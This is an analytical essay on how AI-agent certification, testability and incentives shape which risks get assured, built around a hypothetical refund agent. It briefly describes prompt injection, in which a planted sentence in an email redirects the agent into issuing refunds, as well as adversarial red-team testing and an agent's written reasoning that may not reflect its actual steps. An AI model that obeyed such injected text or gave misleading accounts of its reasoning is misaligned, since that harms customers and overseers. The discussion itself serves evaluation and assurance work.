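# How Ease of Testing Shapes Which AI Agent Risks Get Assured

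## What certifying an AI agent involves, and the claim to be examined

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions, through software tools or interfaces, to reach a goal. Under this definition, a system that looks up a shop order, checks it against the refund policy and sends the money back is an agent, but a chatbot that only explains the policy is not. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports from a workshop of more than forty experts that no agreed definition exists. Some definitions depend on the use of tools, others on the capacity to perceive, plan and act, and some require that the system keep learning. The paper suggests treating agency as a matter of degree and asking what a system can do and how it can fail.

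Companies now give AI agents authority over money and customer records, and buyers want evidence that this is safe. One way to provide it is certification, in which an independent body checks the agent against stated criteria and formally states that it meets them. Some of this checking is done through tests, and some risks are much easier to test for than others, so certificates may end up covering what is easy to test.

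A hypothetical refund agent illustrates the suspicion. A retailer lets the agent issue refunds of up to $200, and work reaches it in four ways. Customers' apps send it text through an API, a channel by which one program sends requests to another. Some old orders are in a back-office program that has no API, so the agent reads the screen, clicks and types as a clerk would, which makes it a graphical-interface agent. It also answers the phone. Finally, it is a workflow-embedded agent because it runs inside the retailer's customer-management software, where an incoming email can start it with no employee watching.

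Some of the agent's risks, such as paying out money without authority, arise on every route, while others are specific to one. On the screen, the agent may click the row below the right one and refund the wrong person. On the phone, it may hear "fifteen" as "fifty", or accept a caller's stated identity without checking it. In the email workflow, a sender may plant a sentence that redirects the agent (prompt injection), and the agent may issue a refund before anyone has read the message.

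### Tests, documents and what a certificate states

In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) distinguish risk assessment, which identifies potential harms, their severity and their likelihood, from evaluation, which runs the system to find out whether the failures happen, how often and under which conditions. In their view, a list of risks stays symbolic without evaluation, and evaluation needs such a list as a standard for judging results.

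The remaining terms predate AI. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for them, defines testing as determining characteristics of an object according to a procedure. An audit is broader, because the auditor gathers any kind of relevant information and judges objectively how far the object fulfils requirements set in advance. The next steps are a review of the results, a decision, and a statement that the object fulfils the requirements. This statement is a declaration if the retailer issues it about its own agent, and a certification if the issuer is a body that is independent of the retailer and has no interest in using the agent. ISO/IEC add that the statement gives no contractual or legal guarantee by itself.

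Assurance differs from certification. It is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a given system in a given use keeps a risk under control. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) runs a certification scheme for agents and so has a commercial interest. Its *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, distinguishes the two terms. Certification ordinarily indicates that a system meets specified criteria, whereas assurance for a particular deployment concerns whether the controls suit that use and, where relevant, work. If the criteria did not mention telephones, the refund agent's certificate could be accurate and still give its owner little assurance.

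AIUC also gives an example in which the risk is that an agent attempts an unauthorized refund or calls the wrong payment tool. One body of evidence covers how the company has set up its controls: the settings that determine which tools the agent may use, the transaction limits, the records of past tool calls and, if the company chooses, a rule that a person approves sensitive actions. The other body of evidence comes from an independent assessor who tries to make the agent take unauthorized actions, reach restricted data or make decisions outside its remit.

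Documentary evidence consists of policies, configurations, logs and records that an auditor inspects without running the agent. Test evidence comes from running it. The two kinds have different limits. An auditor who finds a $200 refund limit in a configuration file can't tell from it whether a customer could talk the agent into three $200 refunds for one $600 order. An assessor can find out by trying it, but the result covers only the approach and the version of the agent tested. Logs are documentary evidence but resemble test evidence in that they record the agent actually running, though on inputs that no tester chose.

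The documents matter as much as the tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that even rigorous tests of models and systems are not enough on their own, because risk also comes from hardware, governance and how a company makes decisions. The paper is about developers of the most capable models, but the point also applies to a retailer. No test of the refund agent will show who may raise the $200 limit, or whether anybody answers the alarm at weekends. Some documents should be treated with caution. AIUC advise against relying on an agent's own written reasoning, which may not reflect the steps that produced the action, and prefer records of inputs, tool calls, permissions and results.

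Some tests that seem to provide evidence about an agent may not. Many safety assessments describe a situation to a language model in a few sentences and ask what it would do, for example whether the refund agent's model would pay a customer who has no receipt. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answer is a poor guide to what the agent does. The working agent receives a long, messy stream of orders and messages instead of a tidy summary, and nobody points out which fact matters. It acts through tools instead of picking from two or three options, and its earlier actions change what it meets next. The questionnaire therefore lacks construct validity, meaning that it does not measure what it is meant to measure. They concede that their evidence is preliminary and that the question remains open, but an auditor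 who relied on such answers would learn rather little about the agent.

### From scoping to retest

AIUC's certification scheme, AIUC-1, follows the usual order of steps. Schellman, an audit firm that sells these assessments, says in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) that the whole process takes four to eight weeks for most organizations.

Certification begins with scoping, when the parties settle which system the certificate will cover. Schellman expects companies with several agents to start with the riskiest, meaning those with the most autonomy, the most sensitive data or the worst consequences if they fail. The security practitioner Lenny Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, stresses that the vendor decides what counts as an agent and which agent to put forward, and has similar discretion over the tools, data flows and setting. On that account, the retailer could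 put forward its text channel and leave the phone line for another year, and the certificate would be accurate but of little use to anyone who relies on the phone line.

The next step is a gap assessment, in which AIUC's staff review the company's policies, technical documentation, safeguards and testing procedures to find what the criteria require that the company lacks. The company then closes the gaps with AIUC's help. For the retailer, this might mean writing a plan for handling mistaken refunds and adding a check on repeated payments to the same account.

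AIUC then runs technical tests, using adversarial scenarios to check the agent for prompt injection, leaked data, unsafe tool calls, harmful outputs and hallucinations (invented facts). Sensiba, another audit firm in the scheme, says an agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts before a certificate is issued, and an auditor also reviews production code, configuration and logs. A buyer of the refund agent would want to know whether those prompts reach it as typed text, on-screen content or speech over the phone.

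In the full audit, an accredited outside auditor judges whether the evidence shows conformity, and AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate. Zeltser points out that AIUC wrote the framework, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser adds that vendors choose their auditors, who compete for repeat business. AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would bear losses on certified agents. The scheme therefore creates incentives for both leniency and strictness, and its design does not determine which is stronger.

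After issuing a certificate, AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter between annual audits. This is a form of what ISO/IEC call surveillance, which means repeating the checks so that the statement stays valid. Agents need more surveillance than most products. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing the model and the software around it, and users change what they do with it. AIUC lists changes that should prompt a new review, including a new model version, new tools, wider permissions and higher approval thresholds. It generally prefers to recheck only the affected controls, provided the company can show that the rest has stayed the same. If the retailer raised its refund limit from $200 to $2,000, it would need to retest the refund authority, but perhaps not the storage of call recordings.

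Other certificates rely much more on documents. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI across an organization, certifies the management system, not any particular agent. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, auditors spend the first stage reading documents and meeting staff, which takes a day or two. In the second stage, typically four to twelve weeks later, they examine whether the management system works in practice. A retailer could pass both stages even if its refund agent pays the wrong people.

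### The claim, in three parts

The suspicion about certificates runs together several things that could be true or false separately. It helps to split it into three propositions:

1. Testing effort goes to risks that are cheap to test.
2. The tested part of a certificate follows that effort.
3. As a result, certificates leave out risks specific to agents that operate screens, speak or run inside business workflows.

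The words "as a result" in the last proposition are the hardest part to establish. Researchers might concentrate on cheap tests while certifiers commission expensive ones of their own, so the skew in research would not affect certificates. Certificates might barely cover phone calls because few vendors have submitted phone agents, not because of the cost of testing. A certifier might also address a phone risk through documents, for instance by requiring a person to approve any refund that a caller requests. The certifier would not have neglected that risk, even though nobody had tested it.

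The closest thing to an official statement of the worry is in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a 2026 guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies in ten jurisdictions. The guide warns that automating the grading of tests can create "selection pressure towards constructs that are readily machine-scoreable", and away from what the evaluator wanted to know. It also predicts that automated evaluations will be among the first that new third-party evaluators run. The mechanism is plausible, but the guide offers no measurements of how often this happens. Tests of agents are outside the guide's scope, though it notes that much of its advice applies to them. Tabassi and colleagues write that field trials and tests tailored to one domain are expensive, which limits who can evaluate and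 which methods last. They do not show that certifiers drop particular risks for that reason.

Others have called the worry the streetlight effect, after the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in a park but looks for them under a street lamp because the light is better there. Hellrigel-Holderbaum presented the argument against questionnaires in a talk titled *The Streetlight Effect in AI Safety Assessments*. In the paper, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest that practical feasibility "likely" explains why assessors question models instead of watching agents, which is a reasonable guess about motive. But the analogy assumes that the serious risks are hard to test for, just as the drunk knows his keys are in the park. For agents, someone has to show this, since many serious risks may be easy to test for.

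### What else could explain the pattern

If certificates turn out to contain many tests of typed attacks and few of phone calls, ease of testing would be one of several possible explanations.

Severity might explain which risks get tested better than ease of testing does. Testers may focus on prompt injection because it can empty a customer database, and its being easy to test may be a coincidence. Schellman's advice to begin with the highest-risk agents fits this explanation. Comparing risks that are similarly severe but not equally easy to test would help separate the two explanations. For example, a wrong $200 refund costs the retailer $200 whether the request came by text or by phone. If testers still concentrate on text, which is easier to test, the severity of each mistake cannot be the reason. Volume might be, since it makes sense to test text more if nineteen in twenty refunds are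 requested that way. A fair comparison therefore also has to account for how often each channel is used.

Buyers' demand is another possible explanation for which tests a certificate includes. Schellman reports that enterprise buyers increasingly put AI governance requirements into their vendor evaluations, and Zeltser calls buyers' requests the clearest reason for a vendor to seek the certificate. These observations explain why companies get certified, but not why a certificate includes one test and lacks another. Explaining that would require buyers' questionnaires and contracts. If buyers of phone agents ask for results from phone tests and certificates do not supply them, demand is a poor explanation. If buyers' requests match what certificates contain, the finding would be harder to interpret, because buyers may have learned to ask for whatever figures vendors can already produce.

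Law could also explain what certificates cover, since a statute that named the risks to test would determine their content however easy or hard the tests were. On El Filali and Bedar's reading, regulators have mostly not named those risks. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a class that covers only the most capable or far-reaching models, to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools", but it gives little guidance on what those should be. The risk-management framework from the American standards agency NIST, which is not binding law, also leaves open how much evaluation is enough. So the law may require a company to test something, while convenience determines what it tests. If tests of a given risk multiply just after a legal duty takes effect, and only where the duty applies, the increase should be attributed to the law.

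The clearest evidence would come from a sudden drop in the cost of testing. Suppose a new tool lets a tester place ten thousand simulated phone calls overnight. The tool doesn't change the harm from a misheard refund, and the law and buyers' demands stay roughly the same. If phone tests then become much more common and certifiers start to require them, the difficulty of testing had probably held them back. If certifiers had already required phone tests for years, despite the great expense of having people make the calls, that would cast serious doubt on the claim.

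## What makes a risk easy or hard to test

To find out whether the refund agent ever overpays, a tester must be able to create a situation in which it might, and then see whether it did. Software engineers call the first ability controllability and the second observability. Testability depends on both, and is how easily a system or a requirement allows tests that would reveal a failure. These ideas are decades older than AI agents, and they explain much of why one test of the refund agent costs cents and another costs dollars.

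### From control theory to the standards

Engineers first applied controllability and observability to physical systems and electronic circuits. Freedman (1991), in *Testability of Software Components*, applied them to programs. Freedman calls a program observable if the same input always produces the same output, and controllable if every output its specification allows results from some input.

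Freedman gives the example of a function that multiplies its input by a number stored elsewhere in the program. Given 3, it returns 0 when the stored number is 0 and 6 when the stored number is 2. A tester who sees only inputs and outputs can't explain the difference. Making the stored number a second input that the tester sets solves the problem. The refund agent presents the same problem when it pays order 1182 on Monday and refuses it on Tuesday because it has already paid. Resetting the order database before each run removes the discrepancy.

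Freedman measures hidden state like this in binary inputs, the base-2 logarithm of the number of combinations of hidden values. If the agent's answer depends on the order's status (four values), the customer's membership level (four) and whether an earlier refund exists (two), there are 32 combinations, or 5 binary inputs. Every further yes-or-no fact doubles the number of cases in an exhaustive test. Freedman also had eight students build and test a text-formatting program twice, first by translating an existing one and then from a new design. Half of them wrote observable and controllable specifications for the second round, and relative to their own first-round times, they took 27% less time than the rest. This result is only suggestive, because each group had four students and they recorded their own hours.

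In 1994 Robert Binder, writing about object-oriented software, gave controllability and observability the plainer meanings that most testers now use. Controllability is the tester's ability to put the system in a chosen state and give it chosen inputs. Observability is the ability to see its outputs and internal effects. *Improving the Testability of Object-oriented Software during Testing and Debugging Processes* (Khatri, Chhillar and Singh, 2013) quotes Binder's reasoning that a tester who can't control the input can't be sure what caused an output, and one who can't see the output can't be sure how the system processed the input.

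The 1990 glossary of the engineering association IEEE defines testability for requirements as well as systems, which matters for certificates. A system is testable to the degree that it makes it easy to set test criteria and run the tests, and a requirement is testable to the degree that its wording allows this. ISO/IEC 25010, the 2011 international standard on software quality, defines testability by the "effectiveness and efficiency" with which people can set criteria and run tests, so it covers both how well the tests work and the resources they take.

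A certificate states that an agent meets certain criteria, so a criterion too vague to test can keep a risk out of the tests even when the agent is easy to test. A tester can check "The agent never pays more than $200 on one order" as written, but would need a definition of "appropriately" to check "The agent treats callers appropriately". A certifier could replace the second criterion with a testable one, such as "The agent reads the amount back before paying", but an agent could do that every time and still be rude or pay the wrong caller.

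Garousi, Felderer and Kılıçaslan (2018), in *A survey on software testability*, mapped 208 papers. The definitions they collected split about equally between how easy it is to run tests and how readily tests reveal faults. Papers named observability most often as a factor (101 papers), followed by controllability (82), and 133 papers proposed ways to measure testability. The evidence is thin for so many papers, since 109 of the 182 that used an example system used only one, and only four papers dealt with web applications. No one has yet worked out a theory of testability for agents. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, call for one that would extend the two classical notions.

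Testability also depends on who is testing and what tools they have. Binder's list of factors includes the test tools and the development process as well as the program itself. A phone line may be hard to test for an audit firm with no telephone equipment, but easy for a company that supplies call centres. *A Testability Analysis Framework for Non-Functional Properties* (Felderer, Marculescu and colleagues, 2018) states that lower testability means more effort per test, and so less testing in a fixed amount of time. This is the mechanism behind the suspicion about certificates, although it only applies if testers have fixed budgets and don't set aside more for the difficult risks.

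### Why a fault can stay hidden

Even a tester with good control of a program and a good view of it may run many tests without seeing a fault. Voas (1992), in *PIE*, splits the chance of seeing a fault into three parts. The program has to execute the faulty code, the execution has to corrupt the program's state by making a stored value wrong, and the corruption has to reach an output. If any of these steps doesn't happen, the test passes and the fault goes undetected.

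*Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, by Voas and Miller, explains how to estimate each part. A tool counts how often random inputs reach a given line of code. It then alters the line and counts how often this changes the stored values. If they change in 345 of 1,000 executions, the estimate is 0.345. Finally, it overwrites a stored value during a run and counts how often this changes the output. Multiplying the three estimates gives the probability that a fault at that line would cause a visible failure in one run.

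A program's estimated testability can be very low even when its code is rated as simple. *An Empirical Comparison of a Dynamic Software Testability Metric* (Voas, Miller and Payne, 1993) analysed a Boeing 737 landing program of about 3,000 lines that had never failed as far as NASA knew. The analysis used 2,000 random landings in calm, moderate and very strong winds. A standard measure of code complexity had rated all 58 of the program's functions as simple, but only 15 had testability scores above 0.01, and the developers could worry less about those. The estimate for the whole program was below 0.00000025, from which the tool recommended 11,982,927 tests.

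Voas and Miller also report that programs with many possible inputs and few possible outputs tend to hide faults. The refund agent is an extreme case if the tester sees only its verdict. It reads a long conversation and an order history and ends with "refunded" or "refused", so many different mistakes can produce the same verdict. Voas and Miller advise designers to let each component expose more of its internal state, against the usual advice to hide it.

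Later evidence suggests that in ordinary software, corruption usually does reach the output. Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs*, ran faulty and corrected versions of programs side by side and compared their internal values. Across 386 real bugs, the rate at which corruption died out before becoming visible was about 0% when they tested single functions. It rose to 11.4% when they tested a whole program, using 132 bugs from a compiler. Earlier studies, many of them with artificial faults, had found rates anywhere from under 5% to 78%. However, a compiler writes out an entire file, where a wrong value has far more places to show up than in an agent's one-line confirmation. For tests of whole systems, Jahangirova and colleagues recommend checking intermediate steps as well as the final output. Huo and colleagues likewise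 say that many agent failures are visible only in the trajectory, the recorded sequence of reasoning, tool calls and responses.

None of the measurements by Voas or Jahangirova and their colleagues involved a language model, and a model's faults aren't in a line of code that a tool could alter. But the three steps are still a good way to work out where a test would miss an agent's failure.

### How many runs, and at what price

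Suppose the refund agent sometimes confuses customers who share a surname. One test run in ten involves such a pair. In half of those runs, the agent opens the wrong customer's record and pays the wrong person. The tester reads only the confirmation message, which includes the payee's name in 2% of cases. The chance of seeing the failure in any one run is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.001.

If the runs are independent and each reveals the failure with probability p, the chance that n runs all miss it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Setting this to 5% gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once:

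n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001, the tester needs 2,995 runs. Suppose the agent starts to log which account it pays, but only for card refunds, and the tester checks the log. If this raises the last factor from 0.02 to 0.4, p becomes 0.02 and 149 runs are enough, even though the agent pays the wrong person as often as before.

The prices below rest on two assumed figures, 5 cents for an automated run and $15 for a test that a person carries out.

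| | Confirmation message only (2,995 runs) | With the payment log (149 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated, $0.05 per run | $149.75 | $7.45 |
| Human-run, $15 per run | $44,925 | $2,235 |

In this example, automation cuts the cost of testing by a factor of 300, while better logging cuts it by a factor of 20. A tester with $150 can afford 3,000 automated runs or 10 human ones. Ten runs give a 95% chance of catching a failure only if it occurs in at least about 26% of runs, and a certifier would hope the vendor had already noticed a failure that common.

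Human testers may catch more failures than software does, which partly offsets their higher cost. If a human tester spotted every wrong payment, the last factor would be 1, and 59 runs would be enough. Those runs would cost $885, still about six times as much as the automated series without the log.

Controlling the input reduces the number of runs almost as much as having the log does. A tester who suspects a problem with surnames can choose only orders where two customers share one, which raises the first factor from 0.1 to 1 and cuts the series without the log to 299 runs. With the log as well, p becomes 0.2 and 14 runs, costing 70 cents or $210, are enough. But the tester has to think of surnames first, so large numbers of cheap random runs are most useful for finding mistakes that nobody thought of.

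These figures leave out the work of building the tests and reading the results. Garousi and colleagues cite an example from the software tester James Bach in which a team boasts of running 10,000 tests in under an hour each night, while one person spends four hours a day processing the results.

The conclusion to draw from a clean series of tests also depends on how likely the agent was to contain the fault beforehand. A fault that causes a failure once in a thousand runs, on average, has a 95% chance of showing up within 2,995 runs, but passing them all does not make an agent 95% likely to be free of it. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, raised this objection to the way Voas and colleagues drew confidence from tests, arguing that two programs can earn the same confidence figure and deserve different degrees of trust. For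 example, after 2,995 runs without a failure, an agent that began with a 50% chance of containing the fault has about a 5% chance, while one that began at 90% still has a 31% chance.

Bertolino and Strigini also prefer to help testers notice faults by showing them more of the software's internal state, and they reject the idea of making the software fail more readily. A program that turns every internal error into a wrong output is easy to test, but its users get more wrong outputs. The payment log lets the tester see more of the agent's internal state without making the agent any more likely to pay the wrong person.

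### Deciding whether a run failed

The surname example assumes that the tester can recognise a wrong payment, which is often the hard part. Testers call whatever decides whether a test passed an oracle. It can be a rule, a check of the final state, a model or a person. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues use the term "test oracle problem" for the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect. Without an automated oracle, a person has to judge each run, which creates a bottleneck in automating tests. Generating 3,000 conversations overnight helps little if someone has to read them all.

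A program can check the refund agent's work by comparing the amount, order and account with the correct ones. It is harder for a program to judge a claim that a vase arrived broken when the customer has no photograph and the policy asks for "reasonable evidence". Two experienced clerks might disagree about it. Bertolino and Strigini point out that automated oracles mostly check conditions that are necessary for correct behaviour but not sufficient. For example, a rule that flags any payment over $200 would miss a $150 refund to a stranger.

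For this reason they define testability as the chance that a given oracle rejects a run of a faulty program, so it depends partly on the oracle. If the oracle catches only 80% of the failures it has the information to detect, the surname test without the log needs 3,744 runs instead of 2,995. False alarms can be a bigger problem. An oracle that wrongly flags 1% of sound runs would raise about 30 false alarms in 2,995 runs, against about three real failures, and a person would have to sort them out. The error rate of an automated judge, a language model that does the grading, therefore affects both how many runs a test needs and how much human review it requires.

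Agents make the problem worse because more than one answer can be correct. Huo and colleagues describe correctness in agents as a distribution of acceptable answers, whereas ordinary software usually has one expected output. Checks have to be loose enough to allow different phrasing or a different order of steps, but tight enough to catch a wrong payee. One way around this is metamorphic testing, which compares runs with each other. A tester may not know the right decision about the broken vase, but can request the same refund in two wordings and flag the agent if it pays one and refuses the other. The method only detects inconsistency, so an agent that wrongly refused both would pass.

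Random variation also makes agents harder to test. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the agent may handle the same request differently each time. According to Huo and colleagues, a test can pass once and fail the next time even though nobody has changed the system. Such an agent doesn't meet Freedman's condition for observability, which is that repeating an input repeats the output. Resetting the database doesn't remove this variation, because it comes from inside the agent.

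Retests are especially weak evidence when an agent's behavior varies between runs. Suppose an assessor finds a failure that occurs in 2% of runs, the vendor adjusts the agent's instructions, and the assessor repeats the test ten times without seeing the failure. Even if the vendor had fixed nothing, ten clean runs would happen 82% of the time. One clean repeat of the failing case would be enough for a deterministic program, but here the assessor needs about 149 for 95% confidence. "Retested and passed" therefore means little in an audit report without the number of runs. Developers could replay a failure exactly if the random choices and tool responses were recorded, but Huo and colleagues find that current testing frameworks offer limited support for this.

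### The refund agent's four routes

The table below rates the four routes by which requests reach the refund agent. The agent is hypothetical, so the ratings are judgements. They assume the tester has a copy of the order database and no special equipment.

| Route | Controllability | Observability | Oracle | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text through the API | High: the tester sends exact words and resets the orders | High: replies and tool calls arrive as text | Good for payments, weak for tone and discretion | Low |
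| Screen | Medium: each run needs the back-office program with the same windows and records | Medium: the final record is easy to read, stray clicks less so | Good for the final record, weak for harm along the way | Medium |
| Phone | Low to medium: words are easy to script, but accents, noise and interruptions are not | Medium: a recording holds what the caller said, but not what the agent took it to mean | Good for amounts, weak for manner and doubtful identities | High with human callers, lower with synthetic speech |
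| Email workflow | Low to medium: emails are easy to send, but the state of connected records is hard to reproduce | Low: effects spread across several systems and may appear late | Good for payments, weak for whether an employee should have stepped in | Low once a copy of the workflow exists, high before that |

Text does best in every column, which is consistent with the suspicion about certificates. But the oracle column varies less than the others, because money leaves the same accounts however the request arrives, so checking the payment records works for all four routes. The routes differ mostly in the effort of setting up the situation and the cost of running it.

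Ratings by route also hide large differences between risks on the same route. Some risks in speaking or workflow-embedded agents are fairly easy to test. To test for prompt injection by email, a tester plants an instruction in a message to a test inbox and checks whether the agent paid. A tester can also script a request to see whether a speaking agent confuses "fifteen" with "fifty", and check the amount paid. On the text route, meanwhile, nobody has a quick test for whether the agent uses its discretion as fairly for customers who write poorly as for articulate ones.

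### Hard in principle, or lacking a harness

Many of the low ratings would improve if someone built a test harness, which is software that sets up an environment, runs the agent in it and records what happens. Business software has long had the same problem. In *How Testable is Business Software?*, Schrammel (2020) analysed about 8 million lines of Java in 40 open-source projects and found that on average 21% of the lines were not unit-testable, meaning a developer could not easily test them in isolation. The obstacles included files, networks, clocks, random numbers and hidden side effects. Schrammel has a partly commercial interest in the problem, as an employee of a company that sells automatic test generators, which struggle with such code.

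One of Schrammel's examples fits the refund agent well. A developer wants to test what happens when a product expires after 30 days, but waiting 30 days for each test is impractical. If the program reads the time from a clock that the test can replace, the developer can set the clock forward and see the result immediately. A retailer with a 30-day limit on returns could do the same, since the risk looked hard to test only because the test had no way to control the time.

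Huo and colleagues report a similar gap in agent software. Only about 7–8% of tests in open-source agent projects concern qualities such as security, performance, resilience or privacy. One reason they give is that agent frameworks rarely let a tester simulate a tool that times out or an unreachable service. Someone could build the tooling to do this.

Whether anyone builds a test harness depends on who pays for it. If a harness for synthetic phone calls costs an assumed $30,000 to build and cuts the price of a call from $15 to 5 cents, it pays for itself after about 2,007 calls. A retailer that needs 149 calls would lose money on it, but a certifier that ran 149 calls on each of 20 agents would recover the cost by the 14th agent. A harness can therefore go unbuilt for years even though it would be cheap for the industry as a whole.

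Other risks would stay hard to test even with the best equipment. A failure that occurs once in ten million runs takes about 30 million runs to detect, or $1.5 million at 5 cents each, and the simulation would have to resemble real customers closely enough for the failure to occur at all. Fraudsters may spend months learning which stories the agent accepts, and an overnight test can't include tricks they haven't invented yet. There is no agreed oracle for judging whether an agent uses its discretion fairly, and more runs don't supply one. Building a harness also means that the version under test may differ from the one in use, a problem Freedman noted in 1991, when testers were already modifying programs to make them testable.

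A certificate may omit different risks for different reasons. Testing for misheard amounts mainly takes money and equipment, so if a certifier leaves them out, a plausible explanation is that other risks were easier to test. If it leaves out a test of fair discretion, a bigger budget would not have produced a pass mark that everyone accepts. The certifier would have to use documentary evidence, such as a rule that sends disputed refunds to an employee, or ask the vendor to redesign the agent.

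## Why testing effort goes to what is easy to measure

Effort might go to risks that are easy to test partly because a tester with a fixed budget can run more tests by choosing cheap ones. Economists have studied another reason, which is that people rewarded for measurable work may take time for it from work that nobody measures. A developer could then spend more hours on testing than before and still check less of what is hard to measure.

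### A model with two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out when this happens. They start from a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing, and drill the basic skills in the exam. The model shows when the critics are right. (Economists call the person who does the work an "agent", which has nothing to do with AI agents, so "worker" is the safer word here.)

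Suppose the company that builds the refund agent employs a tester with two tasks. One is to write automated tests of payments. The other is to read conversations and judge whether the agent uses its discretion fairly. The company can count the payment tests and pay a bonus for them, but it has no measure of how carefully the tester reads. Call the effort on payment tests t₁ and the effort on reading t₂, and let the personal cost of both to the tester be

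C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − t₁ − t₂

The squared terms mean that each further unit of effort on a task is more tiring than the last. The term ½t₁t₂ means that effort on one task makes effort on the other more tiring, because both draw on the same attention. The last two terms lower the total, because the tester likes doing some of each task and would do that much without a bonus.

The tester adds effort to each task until the last unit costs as much as it earns. With a bonus of *a* per unit of payment testing and nothing for reading, this gives two equations:

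t₁ + ½t₂ − 1 = a

t₂ + ½t₁ − 1 = 0

Without a bonus, the tester puts an effort of 0.67 into each task. A bonus of 0.6 raises the effort on payment tests to 1.47 and cuts the effort on reading to 0.27. Total effort rises from 1.33 to 1.73, even though effort on reading falls by 60%. In the full model, the company has only a noisy measure of effort. The noise makes the bonus payout uncertain for the tester, but for a given bonus it doesn't change how the tester divides effort between the tasks.

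Whether the bonus helps the company depends on how much each task is worth to it. If a unit of reading is worth twice as much as a unit of payment testing, the work is worth 2.0 without the bonus (0.67 + 2 × 0.67) and 2.0 with it (1.47 + 2 × 0.27), so the company gains nothing even though payment testing more than doubles. If the two tasks are worth the same, the value of the work rises from 1.33 to 1.73, and some bonus makes sense. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the best bonus in this example, which has no measurement error, is the value of a unit of payment testing minus half the value of a unit of reading. That is 0.5 if both are worth 1, and zero if reading is worth twice as much.

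The drop in reading depends on two assumptions. The tasks have to compete for effort, and the tester has to do some reading without a bonus in the first place. Changing either assumption changes the result:

| Assumptions | Payment tests / reading, no bonus | Payment tests / reading, bonus of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks compete, some unpaid effort | 0.67 / 0.67 | 1.47 / 0.27 |
| Tasks don't affect each other (no t₁t₂ term) | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.60 / 1.00 |
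| Tasks help each other (−½t₁t₂) | 2.00 / 2.00 | 2.80 / 2.40 |
| Tasks compete, no unpaid effort (no −t₁ − t₂) | 0 / 0 | 0.60 / 0 |

Work on one testing task could well make another easier. If a tester builds a log of the agent's tool calls to test payments, the same log makes conversations quicker to judge, so a bonus for payment tests might lead the tester to read more conversations. In the last row, the bonus does no harm because the tester would never have read conversations without extra pay.

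In the extreme case, an employer should offer no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a home-repair contractor whose punctuality is measurable but whose care is not. If a careless job is worthless, and each hour spent on punctuality is an hour taken from care, the homeowner should pay a fixed price with no reward for finishing on time. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer with two workers should divide the work, giving one the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong rewards, and giving the other the rest. A company could apply this by giving conversation review to somebody whose pay doesn't depend on test counts.

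### Developer, certifier and buyer

The developer is the simplest of the three to fit into the model. Its customers reward what they can see before they buy, such as a certificate or a benchmark score, and its engineers' hours are limited, so time spent on one task leaves less for the others. The developer also has reasons to work on what isn't measured, because customers who get wrong refunds complain and leave. A reward for test results could displace this "unpaid" effort.

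A certifier's incentives are less clear. A fixed fee per certificate doesn't favour any particular test, but competition for clients might. Vendors can compare certifiers on price, speed and the number of attacks they run, but can hardly compare how well each would have caught a misheard amount. AIUC's insurance could counter this by rewarding phone tests as well as text tests, if its policies cover wrong refunds on every route. In the example above, a bonus of 0.6 on both tasks would raise both efforts to 1.07. However, insured losses are a late and noisy measure, and a certifier may issue many certificates before the first large claim.

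A retailer that can't judge how an agent performs on the phone might do better to give certificates less weight, if phone calls matter a lot and certificates draw the vendor's effort away from them. But the retailer's purchasing manager, like the vendor, has one task that is easier to measure than the other. A certificate on file shows a superior that the manager did the job, while twenty trial calls that left a vague bad impression may not. Unlike the employer in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the retailer can also pay for a test that measures phone performance.

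The argument so far is deduced from a model. Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote about teachers, contractors and sales staff, and applying their results to certification requires evidence on how fees and purchasing rules change how people spend their time. Other fields have such evidence.

### Crash tests and general practice

The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, rates cars by crashing them. In 2012 it added a test in which the driver's-side quarter of the car's front hits a barrier at 40 mph. Its engineers later ran the same crash on the passenger's side with seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), only the Hyundai Tucson did well enough for a good passenger-side rating, and the other six ranged from poor to acceptable. Just Auto reported that the passenger-side crash pushed the Toyota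 RAV4's structure inwards by up to 13 inches more than the driver-side crash, and the Nissan Rogue's by 10 inches more. Two models that looked symmetrical also did markedly worse on the passenger's side.

The rating did help the people it covered. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* puts a driver's risk of dying in a frontal crash 12% lower in a good-rated vehicle than in a poor-rated one. Becky Mueller, who led the passenger-side study, defended the manufacturers in Green Car Reports, arguing that quick fixes on the driver's side were better in the short term than delaying improvements. That is reasonable, because every car on the road has a driver and many have no front passenger. Her study compared the two sides of the same cars, so it did not show that passengers had become less safe than before, which is what the model predicts when tasks compete.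 Passengers may only have missed out on an improvement.

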